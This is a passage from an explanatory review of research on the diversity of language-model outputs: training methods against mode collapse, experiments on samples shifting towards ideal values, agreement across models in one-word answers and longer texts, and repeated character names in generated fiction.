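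On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 per cent of the gap in diversity between the standard tuned model and the base model. The annotated models were also more diverse on three other benchmarks. Larger annotated models kept more variety, the reverse of the pattern under ordinary SFT. But the method requires annotated pretraining data, so developers cannot simply apply it to a finished model. It also addresses only SFT, so a later round of preference training could still narrow the choice of descriptions.

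*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) changes the reinforcement-learning stage instead. In *mode-conditioned reinforcement learning*, six copies of a prompt carry different instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and the same model answers all six. Each answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality is above a threshold based on five answers from the original model, it also earns a reward for being different:

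*d*ᵢ = min (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))/2, where the minimum is over the other five answers *j*.

Here *e* is the vector that represents an answer's meaning. Using the nearest answer prevents one outlier from earning the reward for the whole group. If two roles answer "navy" and "navy blue", neither earns much for being different, even if the other four answers are far away. The quality threshold stops the model from earning the reward with irrelevant text, and other penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number.

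The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this method. Across four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, the trained model's semantic diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to answers chosen for both quality and variety. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, the original gave 18, and a prompting method that uses random strings to vary the answers gave 16.

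Part of the gain in semantic diversity is expected, because the training reward uses the same kind of measure. The extra variety also depends on the role instructions. Without them, the model returns to its standard behaviour, which is useful for factual questions but means that answers to ordinary requests may not become more varied.

Annotation-anchored training is designed to keep the frequencies learned in pretraining, so it could help a model match a population if those frequencies are already about right. Mode-conditioned training pushes answers apart regardless of how common each one is among people. It is better suited to finding many ideas than to simulating a survey, where it could replace mode collapse with answers that vary more than people's do. Fine-tuning on survey data trains a model directly on the distribution of people's answers.

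## Average, ideal and sampled answers across 500 concepts

A model's answers can shift towards the ideal as well as vary too little. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) reported this shift in GPT-4 in *Exploring Value Biases*. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), by the same four researchers, extended the test to 500 concepts and 15 models. The idea comes from experiments in which people showed a similar shift when they gave the first number that came to mind.

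### What comes to people's minds

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some gave the average amount, some the ideal amount and some a "normal" amount. For hours of television a day, the mean answers were 4.0 (average), 2.3 (ideal) and 3.0 (normal). The normal amount was on the ideal side of the average for 15 of the 20 quantities, and for 14 of those it fell between the average and the ideal.

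Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, showed 100 people phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", without the word "normal", and asked for the first number that came to mind, if possible within five seconds. Another 100 people judged the averages or the ideals. The first numbers were on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities, and for 26 of those they were between the average and the ideal. The average predicted the first numbers more strongly than the ideal did, with coefficients of 0.77 and 0.18 in a regression on logarithmic scales.

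Researchers can't be sure what each person believes about everyday quantities, so Bear and colleagues also invented a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 flubbers had spent on it in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Half the participants learned that more flubbing was healthier, and half that it was riskier. The first numbers that came to participants' minds averaged 60.5 minutes in the first group and 33.8 in the second. Their estimates of the average differed less, at 49.5 and 40.8.

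Multiplying frequency by goodness fitted the answers much better than adding them. If the two multiply, an amount has to be both fairly common and fairly good to come to mind, whereas if they add, a very good amount can come to mind even if nobody ever does it. In the version where more was healthier and the amounts followed a bell curve around 45 minutes, 60 minutes was 0.61 times as common as 45. But it was 2.3 times as good according to the fitted curve, which makes it about 1.4 times as likely to come to mind.

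In a follow-up, Bear and colleagues tested whether any extra information attached to the numbers could have had the same effect. They told some participants that long flubbing was unhealthy, and others that people flubbed for longer at low altitudes, with no difference in enjoyment. The first numbers averaged 34.6 in the health group and 41.2 in the altitude group. The altitude group's first numbers did not differ significantly from its estimate of the average, so goodness itself seems to have had an effect.

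### Three prompts and a measure

Sivaprasad and colleagues put three questions to GPT-4 about each concept, in separate conversations. One asks for the average amount (*A*), one for the ideal amount (*I*) and one for a sample (*S*). In the 2024 version, the third prompt copies the human experiment and asks for the first number that comes to mind. The measure of the shift is

α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*).

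The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α therefore means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. (This α has nothing to do with the one that measures typicality bias.) Because hours and calories are not comparable, there is also a normalized form:

α̂ = α / |*A* − *I*|.

α̂ is 0 if the sample equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. For loads of laundry in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 2.06, an ideal of 3.15 and a sample of 4.1. Here α is 2.04, and α̂ is 1.87 because the sample went past the ideal. The sign test still counts this as a shift towards the ideal.

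For daily cups of coffee, Bear and colleagues' participants gave an average of 2.21, an ideal of 1.84 and a sample (the first number that came to mind) of 2.72. GPT-4 gave an average of 1.85, an ideal of 2.8 and a sample of 2.52. Both samples were more than half a cup above the average. But α is −0.51 for people and +0.67 for GPT-4, because people's ideal was below their average and GPT-4's was above it.

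Both *A* and *I* are the model's own reports, not measured statistics. If GPT-4 overestimates how much television people watch, an accurate sample will look like a shift towards the ideal. The measure can show that a model's answers to different questions disagree, but showing that the sample is wrong requires outside data.

### An invented hobby with a known average

An invented hobby lets the researchers set the average themselves. The prompt introduces "glubbing" and lists the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each amount has a grade from A+ to D−. In one version, doctors recommend glubbing and higher amounts get better grades. In another, doctors warn against long hours and lower amounts get better grades. In the control, amounts near the middle get the best grades. The researchers run each version 100 times, and the model gives a sample each time.

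GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 hours when high amounts had good grades, 36.5 when low amounts did and 44.95 in the control. When Sivaprasad and colleagues asked for the average instead, GPT-4 correctly answered close to 45 in all three versions, so the grades shifted its samples but had little effect on the average it reported.

The samples rose by less than 2 hours when more was better but fell by more than 8 when less was better. The effect also appeared in other models, though not always in the same direction. The table gives mean samples in hours, with the standard deviation of the control samples in the last column.

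| Model | Low amounts graded best | Control | High amounts graded best | Spread in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-7b | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 5.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 2.0 |

Samples from Mistral-7b and Mixtral moved far upwards when high amounts had the best grades, but did not move down when low amounts did. In the latter case, Mixtral's samples were significantly above its reported average, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Still, every model's samples were between 7 and 11 hours higher when high amounts were graded best than when low amounts were. This is the most convincing result in the two papers because it doesn't use the reported averages.

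The last column concerns spread. An example list in the appendix has a standard deviation of about 14 hours, so the two Llama models varied somewhat more than the glubbers did. The Mistral models and GPT-3.5 varied about half as much as the glubbers. Their control samples had roughly the right mean and too little variety, which is averaging. (Low variety is expected at a temperature of 0.)

Sivaprasad and colleagues checked several other explanations:

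- With the grades in random order, the samples did not shift significantly, so the doctors' advice alone was not enough.
- With ten different wordings of the request, the samples were always on the ideal side of the reported average. The shift was 1.3 to 5.9 hours downwards and 1.5 to 2.8 upwards.
- With reasons other than general health, such as sleep quality or social skills, the direction was the same. Two of the five rows in this table have identical means and standard deviations but different p-values, so at least one probably contains a copying error.

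One of the ten wordings told the model to make sure its sample followed the distribution. The samples still averaged 42.9 hours when low amounts had the best grades and 47.8 when high amounts did. This partly answers the objection that the model was giving medical advice. If a prompt says doctors want people to glub as much as possible and then asks for a number, it could easily pass for a request for a recommendation. That reading is much less plausible when the prompt asks for a sample from the distribution.

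The random grades do not show whether goodness causes the shift, because shuffling them removes both the link between hours and health and any order among the labels. A label that rose with the hours but had no value attached, like the altitudes in the flubbing experiment, would distinguish the effect of value from the effect of order. Without such a control, the experiment shows only that ordered grades move the samples, though goodness is the most likely reason.

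### From one hobby to 500 concepts

The glubbing experiment supplied an ideal in the prompt, while the larger experiment tests ideals that a model has picked up in training. It covers 500 concepts from areas such as schooling, health, money, travel and the environment. Examples include the percentage of middle-school students who are bullied and the number of trees a person plants in a year. For GPT-4, 444 of the concepts gave usable results, and the sample was on the ideal side of the average in 304 of them, or 68 per cent. If each side were equally likely, a result that high would practically never occur by chance.

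*A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports the same bias across models and domains, and reports that it grows with model size and with instruction tuning or RLHF. The researchers say they could separate the contributions of pretraining and RLHF only coarsely. They also call the bias "a first-order property of autoregressive sampling", meaning that it comes from generating text token by token. That is hard to reconcile with the reported effect of post-training, because base and post-trained models generate text in the same way, so a difference between them must come from the probabilities they learned.

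The conclusion that users should treat a model's raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt" holds only if the ideal causes the samples to differ from the averages. A difference alone doesn't show this, because two simpler mechanisms can produce many of the same signs.

### How a skewed population imitates an ideal

Many everyday quantities cannot fall below zero but have no firm upper limit. A few people with very high values pull the mean above the median, as the seven-cup drinker does among the ten coffee drinkers. A model that always gives the median therefore answers below the mean. If the behaviour is a vice, the ideal is also below the mean, so the model appears to lean towards the ideal.

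Suppose the mean time spent watching television is 3 hours a day, the median is 2 and the ideal is 1.5. A model that answers 2 has an α of (3 − 2) × 1 = +1, although it has only given the median. The median answer can also have a negative α when the ideal is above the mean. If people exercise for a mean of 4 hours a week, with a median of 2.5 and an ideal of 5.5, the median answer has an α of (4 − 2.5) × (−1) = −1.5.

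A real shift towards the ideal should appear whether the ideal is above or below the average, whereas skew should produce an apparent shift mainly when the ideal is below. The table tests this using the mean answers that both research groups published, and shows how often the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

| Who answered | Ideal below the average | Ideal above the average |
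|---|---|---|
| People, 2018 experiment | 23 of 33 | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-4, 2024 experiment | 22 of 30 | 2 of 6 |

The human results do not fit the skew explanation. People gave first numbers above the average for exercise, sleep, books and three other quantities where they thought more would be better. Fruit and vegetables were the only exception. GPT-4's results do fit the skew explanation. Its samples were below the average for exercise, sleep, fruit and vegetables, and carbohydrates, although its ideals were above the average. With only six such concepts, this is weak evidence, but it counts against a shift towards the ideal.

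Skew alone does not produce the effect. If a model's answers matched the population's distribution, their mean over many runs would approach the population mean, and α would be close to zero. The objection applies to a model that gives a typical value nearly every time. Post-training tends to produce this behavior, so mode collapse could explain why the measured pull grows with instruction tuning. As answers concentrate on the most common value, they move further below the mean of a skewed population, even if the model's training contained nothing about what is good.

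*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this more plausible. It reports that the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it already appears in the logits behind a single sampled answer, and links the gap to post-training for instruction following. The paper does not replicate the work on ideals, and most of the models named in that work, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so it remains uncertain whether current models show the same shift.

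The skew objection does not apply to the glubbing results because the amounts came from a symmetrical curve. In the example list for the version where more was better, the mean is 44.1 hours and the median is 44. In the list for the version where less was better, they are 42.1 and 41. The means differ by 2 hours and the medians by 3, much less than the 10-hour difference between GPT-4's samples.

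The 500 concepts are harder to judge. They include many more virtues than the original 40, which is evidence against skew as the whole explanation. In the environmental domain, 19 of the 26 concepts are things like planting trees, composting and recycling bottles, where the ideal is presumably above the average. If the samples in that domain also lean towards the ideal, as the claim of consistency across domains implies, a habit of giving the median cannot explain it. The total of 304 combines concepts whose ideal is above the average with concepts whose ideal is below it, so separate counts would be much more informative.

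### A program that always answers 3

A more basic problem with the 2024 experiment appears in the answers Sivaprasad and colleagues published for 40 concepts after repeating it at a temperature of 0. GPT-4's sample was 3 for 30 of the concepts and between 2 and 4 for the others. It gave 3 for the minutes a person spends on social media in a day, 3 for the dollars a person cheats on their taxes and 4 for the calories a person consumes in a day.

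These can't be estimates of anything, and they look like a default reply to a request for the first number that comes to mind. Yet 23 of the samples were on the ideal side of the average and only 9 on the other side. The remaining 8 had an α of zero, 7 of them because the reported average and ideal were the same. Sivaprasad and colleagues took the result to confirm that the bias persists at a temperature of 0.

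A program that printed 3 every time would do slightly better. Its answer would be on the ideal side of the average for 24 of these 40 concepts, on the other side for 9 and tied for 7. Fair coin tosses would give a result at least that lopsided about 1 per cent of the time. The program would do well because the reported ideal is below the average for 28 of the concepts, and for 22 of those the average is above 3. A small number therefore tends to fall on the ideal side for concepts such as lying, swearing and smoking.

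| Concept | Average | Ideal | GPT-4's sample | Side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 0 | 3 | Ideal |
| Calories consumed in a day | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4 | Ideal |
| Loads of laundry in a week | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3 | Ideal |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.5 | 8 | 3 | Other |
| Parking tickets in a year | 2.1 | 0 | 3 | Other |

The main 2024 experiment, at a temperature of 0.8, has the same weakness. Most of its samples average between 2.5 and 6, including an average of 3.7 calories a day. GPT-4 was on the ideal side for 24 of 36 concepts, which Sivaprasad and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.033). The program that always prints 3 would score 26. The reported p-value also comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a shift towards the ideal. A two-sided test gives 0.065.

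The sign test uses the wrong null hypothesis here. It assumes that if ideals had no effect on a model's answers, the answers would fall on each side half the time. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that tends to give the same number or the median. A better comparison would be with the score of a simple rule, such as "always 3" or "always the median", on the same concepts.

The 2025 version replaced the request for a first number with a request for a sample. Its glubbing prompt ends "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours". This removes the wording that seems to have triggered the default reply. In a later experiment on recovery times, the samples do follow the reported averages, from about 2 up to about 12. The appendix still reprints the temperature-zero answers as support for the theory.

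The request for a first number lacks the word "ideal", but its wording is otherwise closer to the question about the ideal than to the one about the average, which may matter as much. In both the human experiment and the 2024 one, the question about the average concerns the hours of television "a person watches", while the question about the ideal and the request for a first number both concern the hours "for a person to watch". The request could mean either how much people watch or how much they should watch, and a mixture of the two readings would give answers between the average and the ideal.

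Some of the 500 concepts keep part of this wording, while others drop it. The health concepts include phrases such as "sugary drinks to consume in a week", while many of the environmental ones are plain descriptions, such as "trees planted by a person in a year". If the shift were much stronger for the first kind of phrase, ambiguity would be a better explanation than a hidden ideal. The glubbing prompts in the 2025 version avoid this problem because they use the phrase "glubbing hours", which doesn't specify whether people do them or ought to.

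### Recovery times

To show why the shift could matter, Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate how long patients with certain symptoms would take to recover. In 25 of the 34 entries in the published table, the sampled time was on the same side of the average as the ideal. Of the other nine, six equalled the average and three were on the opposite side. The ideal time was usually shorter than the model's own average, so the sampled time was usually too short as well. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* describes this as an obvious concern for patient safety.

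Some shifts were large. For painful urination with pelvic pain, GPT-4 gave an average of 4.5 but an ideal and a sample of 2.5. Skew does not easily explain the results, because in all four cases where the ideal was longer than the average, the sample was longer too.

However, most of the shifts were small, and rounding could account for many of them. In 16 of the 25 cases, the sample was within 0.5 of the average. The reported averages usually end in .5, as in 2.5, 6.5 and 12.5, while the samples and ideals are often whole numbers. For chest pain with fatigue, the average was 12.5 and both the ideal and the sample were 12. That sample may reflect a preference for a quick recovery, or just for whole numbers.

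The prompts also contain some odd medical questions. Tremors, stiffness, slowed movement and balance problems together suggest Parkinson's disease, from which patients do not recover, but GPT-4 gave an average recovery time of 12.5. The study shows that GPT-4 answers differently when asked for an average than when asked for a sample, which is a good reason to ask for the average. Because the study has no records of real recoveries to compare with, it doesn't show that doctors who relied on the samples would discharge patients too early.

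### Prototypes

The last experiment is about judgements of examples instead of numbers. Bear and Knobe had written six short descriptions for each of eight categories, including dogs, salads, hospitals and grandmothers. Some participants rated how average each example was, others how ideal it was, and others how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example of its category it was. Averageness (coefficient 0.52) and idealness (0.39) both predicted the combined prototypicality rating.

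The most average grandmother, for instance, enjoys baking and loves her grandchildren but is sometimes grumpy and wants to be alone. People found her less prototypical, but more average, than a sweeter grandmother who tells stories and knits. On a scale from 0 to 7, GPT-4 also rated the first grandmother higher for averageness (6.5 against 5.5) and the second higher for prototypicality (6.8 against 6.5).

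GPT-4's average and ideal ratings differed for 46 descriptions, and its prototype rating was on the ideal side of the average rating for 39 of them. Ambiguous wording may explain part of this effect, because "good example of a hospital" could mean an example of a good hospital. The effect is smaller but remains when that question is left out of the published ratings. With the word "prototypical" alone, 31 ratings are on the ideal side, 2 are on the other side and 13 equal the average rating.

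Neither skew nor a single default answer can explain this result, and skew is ruled out because no population of numbers is involved. The ends of the scale do make the result easier to get. GPT-4 rated a purple dog with gigantic ears 0 for averageness, 4.5 for idealness and 1 for being prototypical. Because the averageness rating was 0, any prototypicality rating above 0 had to count as a shift towards the ideal. But GPT-4 also rated a two-month tour of Europe 0 for averageness, 7 for idealness and 5.5 for being a prototypical vacation, and that shift is far too large for the scale to explain.

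The prototype ratings give better evidence than the everyday-quantity sign counts that ideas of what is good influence a model's judgements of what is typical. But the model is rating a description that someone else wrote, so the ratings are not evidence about sampling in the ordinary sense. A model could rate an ideal grandmother as highly prototypical and still write stories about grumpy grandmothers.

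### Whether models and people shift alike

Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared GPT-4's normalized shifts for everyday quantities with people's and found a correlation of −0.02. They conclude from this that the model's values do not match human ones. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* also warns that larger and better models may amplify misalignment.

The near-zero correlation supports neither conclusion, because GPT-4's shifts come from its answers when asked for a first number. If the model answers about 3 whatever the question, its shifts depend on how far each average is from 3. They would then be unrelated to people's shifts even if GPT-4's ideals were identical to people's.

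Another difficulty is that the normalized measure divides by the distance between the average and the ideal, which is sometimes tiny. For the number of car washes in a year, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.02, an ideal of 12.0 and a sample of 3.34. The normalized shift is 8.68 divided by 0.02, or 434, while for most other concepts it is between −10 and 10. This one concept therefore largely determines any ordinary correlation that includes it.

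GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the everyday quantities, while people's mean ideal was zero only for cheating on a partner. People's mean ideal for the percentage of high-school students who drink was 13.7, and GPT-4's was 0. The difference is real, but part of it comes from averaging. If nine people out of ten say 0 and one says 50, the mean ideal is 5, so a model that answers 0, like most of them, will still appear stricter than the group.

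For the prototype ratings, which do not depend on a first number, the correlation between people's and GPT-4's normalized shifts was 0.33, and the shifts had opposite signs in only two cases. So in the one comparison where GPT-4's answers clearly respond to the question, its shifts resemble people's in direction but only loosely in size.

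## When different models give the same answer

Switching from a repetitive model to another adds variety only if the two tend to give different answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short prompts to 105 models, eight times each. All but one had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models answered "oak" for a tree 95 per cent of the time, "hammer" for a tool 95 per cent, and "rose" for a flower 92 per cent. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58 per cent. The remaining prompt was "Pick a word". "Serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 valid answers, or 46 per cent, and the next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times.

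The models come from more than twenty laboratories and range from GPT-3.5 to releases from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Parikh collected the answers between July and early October 2026.

Without the instruction to answer in one word, 95 per cent of replies still led with "oak", so the instruction does not create the agreement. Names of people are an exception, since models asked for one word favoured Picasso as a painter but otherwise tended to start with Vincent van Gogh. Word frequency does not explain the agreement either. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text, the favourite would have averaged 12 per cent of answers instead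 of 63.

### A score for agreement

Parikh scores each answer by its *surprisal*, which is −log₂ of its share among the answers that all the other models gave to the same prompt. Suppose the other models, when asked for a tree, answered "oak" 90 times, "maple" 8 times and "willow" twice. "Oak" then has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.90, or 0.15 bits, and "maple" has 3.64 bits. A model that answers "oak" six times and "maple" twice averages (6 × 0.15 + 2 × 3.64)/8, or about 1.0 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories. Each additional bit means the answers are, on average, half as common among the other models.

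An answer that no other model gave would have an infinite surprisal, so the full formula adds one to every count:

*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [(*n*(*a*) + 1)/(*N* + *V*)].

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model being scored. In the example, "ginkgo" would score −log₂(1/104), or 6.7 bits.

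The score compares a model only with other models. If all the others answered "willow", a model that said "oak" would look original, although many people would also say "oak". The score also doesn't measure how much one model's answers vary. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, which raises its score because most models usually name cheddar, but a user who asked it repeatedly would see no variety.

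The choice of models for the panel seems to have little effect on the ranking. When Parikh compared each model only with models from other families, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original.

### Which models conform

Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Country of origin made almost no difference. The 53 models from leading US laboratories averaged 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese laboratories 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models tuned for role-play or particular communities averaged 2.50.

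Some high-scoring models have the usual most common answers but give other answers more often. At a temperature of 0, the score of one such model, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of all. This check works only for the 58 models whose services applied the temperature setting, which excludes every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

Later releases agreed more with the panel in four of the six largest families: GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. GPT's scores fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's scores also fell until Opus 4.5, but several newer models scored higher again, including Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. DeepSeek's scores went up and down. Across the six families, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27, but it shrank to −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, once Parikh separated small models from large ones. The census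 therefore does not support a general rule that newer models conform more.

Reasoning was more clearly associated with conformity. Of the 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning at its default setting than with it off. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 bits without.

### The shared second choice

Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. "Mustard" accounts for 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla for 95 per cent of the inventors other than Edison, and "mango" for 77 per cent of the fruits other than apple. Answers were also concentrated when Parikh asked 44 of the models for an *unusual* fruit. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but 44 per cent of the answers were "durian" and 34 per cent were "rambutan".

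Smith shows in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* that such a prompt can backfire. One version of the request told five Claude models to imagine all the male or female names in human history as a uniform distribution and pick one. With this version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Amara" for 48 per cent of its female names, and the entropy of its answers fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits.

Smith also found that models from the same company can favour different names. Claude Opus 4.5 gave "Marcus" every time in about a hundred simple requests for a male name. For female names, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured "Sophie" and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured "Lorraine". A model can therefore be extremely repetitive even when other models from the same company favour a different answer. Agreement in the census is strongest for categories with an obvious standard example, such as oak for trees, and first names have no such example.

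### What people say first

People also have favourites, so agreement among models is unusual only if it exceeds agreement among people. Psychologists collect *category norms*, which record how often people name each member of a category. Battig and Montague published a widely used set in 1969, and Van Overschelde and colleagues updated it in 2004 with answers from US undergraduates. The updated norms include the share of participants who gave each answer first, and Parikh compared these shares with the models' answers in 20 categories.

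The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Two randomly drawn model answers would both be "oak" about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for two student answers.

| Category and answer | Students, first answer | Models |
|---|---|---|
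| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

Occupation and country are the two exceptions. Most of the students named their own country, while the models, which have none, spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

These figures pool eight answers from each model but only one from each student. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The models' top answer still received 75 per cent of their votes, compared with 34 per cent for the students' top answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

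The models and students had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92 per cent of the models' votes went to answers that some student had also given. Sharpening the students' distribution, as a low temperature does to a model's, would have made their top answers more common without replacing them. So mode collapse explains why the models agree so much, but not why they often agree on a different answer from the students.

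The comparison is limited because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave only one. A broader group of people would probably vary more than undergraduates from one country, which would widen the gap. The 20 categories also lean towards those with an obvious favourite. These differences could change the size of the gap, but are unlikely to explain one as large as 95 against 31 per cent.

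### Agreement in longer answers

One-word answers are easy to compare, but most requests don't call for them. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, drew 50 answers per query from each model, and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' vector representations.

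The average similarity between pairs of a model's own answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. When answers came from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in a description of iPhone cases.

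These similarities are hard to judge without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues point out that answers to different queries have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same query share a topic, a language and usually a format. As a more demanding baseline, they used pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs were above 0.8.

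On this scale, the lowest average similarity between models is about that of two different ideas. Some excess similarity remains, however. Jiang and colleagues report that 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. This ratio is rough because the heat map behind the 61 per cent appears to count queries by their average similarity, not individual pairs.

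Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, in which answers to "Write a metaphor about time" seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in 3 per cent, and many other images were rarer still. This corrects the two-cluster description, but it also shows stronger agreement than two equal clusters would have.

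Comparing time to a river is an ancient metaphor, but neither study measured how often people use it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small set of human answers but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of them. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the similarity between answers to different queries as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. The census gives stronger evidence that models agree with each other more than people do, because it counts exact matches and includes a human comparison, though an imperfect one.

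### Reward models and disputed answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scoring methods give equally good answers equal scores. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and another 25 compare each of 500 pairs. They correlated the average human judgements with scores from 6 reward models and 4 language-model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. The correlations were lower for answers of similar quality and for answers on which people disagreed.

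Some of this drop would occur even if the automatic scores were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a judge's scores are typically off by half a point. If the average human ratings run from 1 to 5, errors of that size barely change the ranking, but if the selected answers all average between 3.9 and 4.1, the errors are larger than the differences between answers and the correlation falls close to zero. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation because it makes the human averages less certain. When individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.3, compared with 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

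The lower correlations therefore do not show that reward models judge disputed answers less accurately. But the errors still matter for training. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a small difference in reward can almost eliminate an answer when the KL penalty is weak. If different companies' reward models make the same errors, their language models would then lose the same answers.

### Names in fiction

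The names of invented characters can also be compared with records of real people's names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German based on a set of pictures or words. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn from the same model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average. This collision probability is the same as if the names were drawn from about 14 equally common ones.

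| Language | Most common name in stories | Most common name in the register |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara, 18.0% | Jacob, 0.7% |
| Spanish | Leo, 9.2% | Maria, 12.3% |
| French | Leo, 16.6% | Leo, 0.7% |
| German | Elias, 10.0% | Sophie, 1.0% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because the registers cover different groups. For example, the French figures are for children born in 2020, while the Spanish ones are cumulative. Real names can be concentrated too. In the Spanish row, the five most common names cover about 27 per cent of the characters and about 26 per cent of the people in the register, but the two lists share no names. In English, none of the five most common story names is among the register's top 100.

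Authors do not choose characters' names in proportion to births, so published fiction is a better comparison. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. "Elias" appeared in 26.5 per cent of the stories and "lighthouse" in 51.2 per cent. In 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, "Elias" occurred 2.7 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. Short stories with one main character repeat that character's name often, which explains part of this 900-fold difference but not why so many stories use the same name.

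The favourite names still vary between models. Across all of Mozo Quesada and colleagues' stories, in English and other languages, the most common name was Elias for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Tiber for Gemma 3, Leo for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mira for GPT-5.4 Nano. Models seem to draw on overlapping sets of names but use them with different frequencies.

When a model's 20 most common names were banned, others took their place. Gemma 3 began using Hemlock and Fitzwilliam, and the share of English characters whose names appear in the register fell from 52 to 20 per cent. A two-step method worked better, cutting the collision probability by 89 per cent. The model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and a program chose among them. A version that also rejected names already in frequent use lowered the collision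 probability to 0.4 per cent, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues consider lower than in human fiction. This version therefore risks over-dispersion.

### Shared data, copying and similar training

Models from different companies could agree because they learned from largely the same text, because some learned from others' output, or because their developers post-trained them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues do not determine which of these causes are responsible, but openly released checkpoints provide some evidence.

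*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that models learn to converge in pretraining. In its experiments, fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify agreement but not introduce it. Prompts alone could make base models give similarly uniform answers. Parikh's results mostly fit this account. The table shows how often three open models gave the panel's favourite answer after each stage of training.

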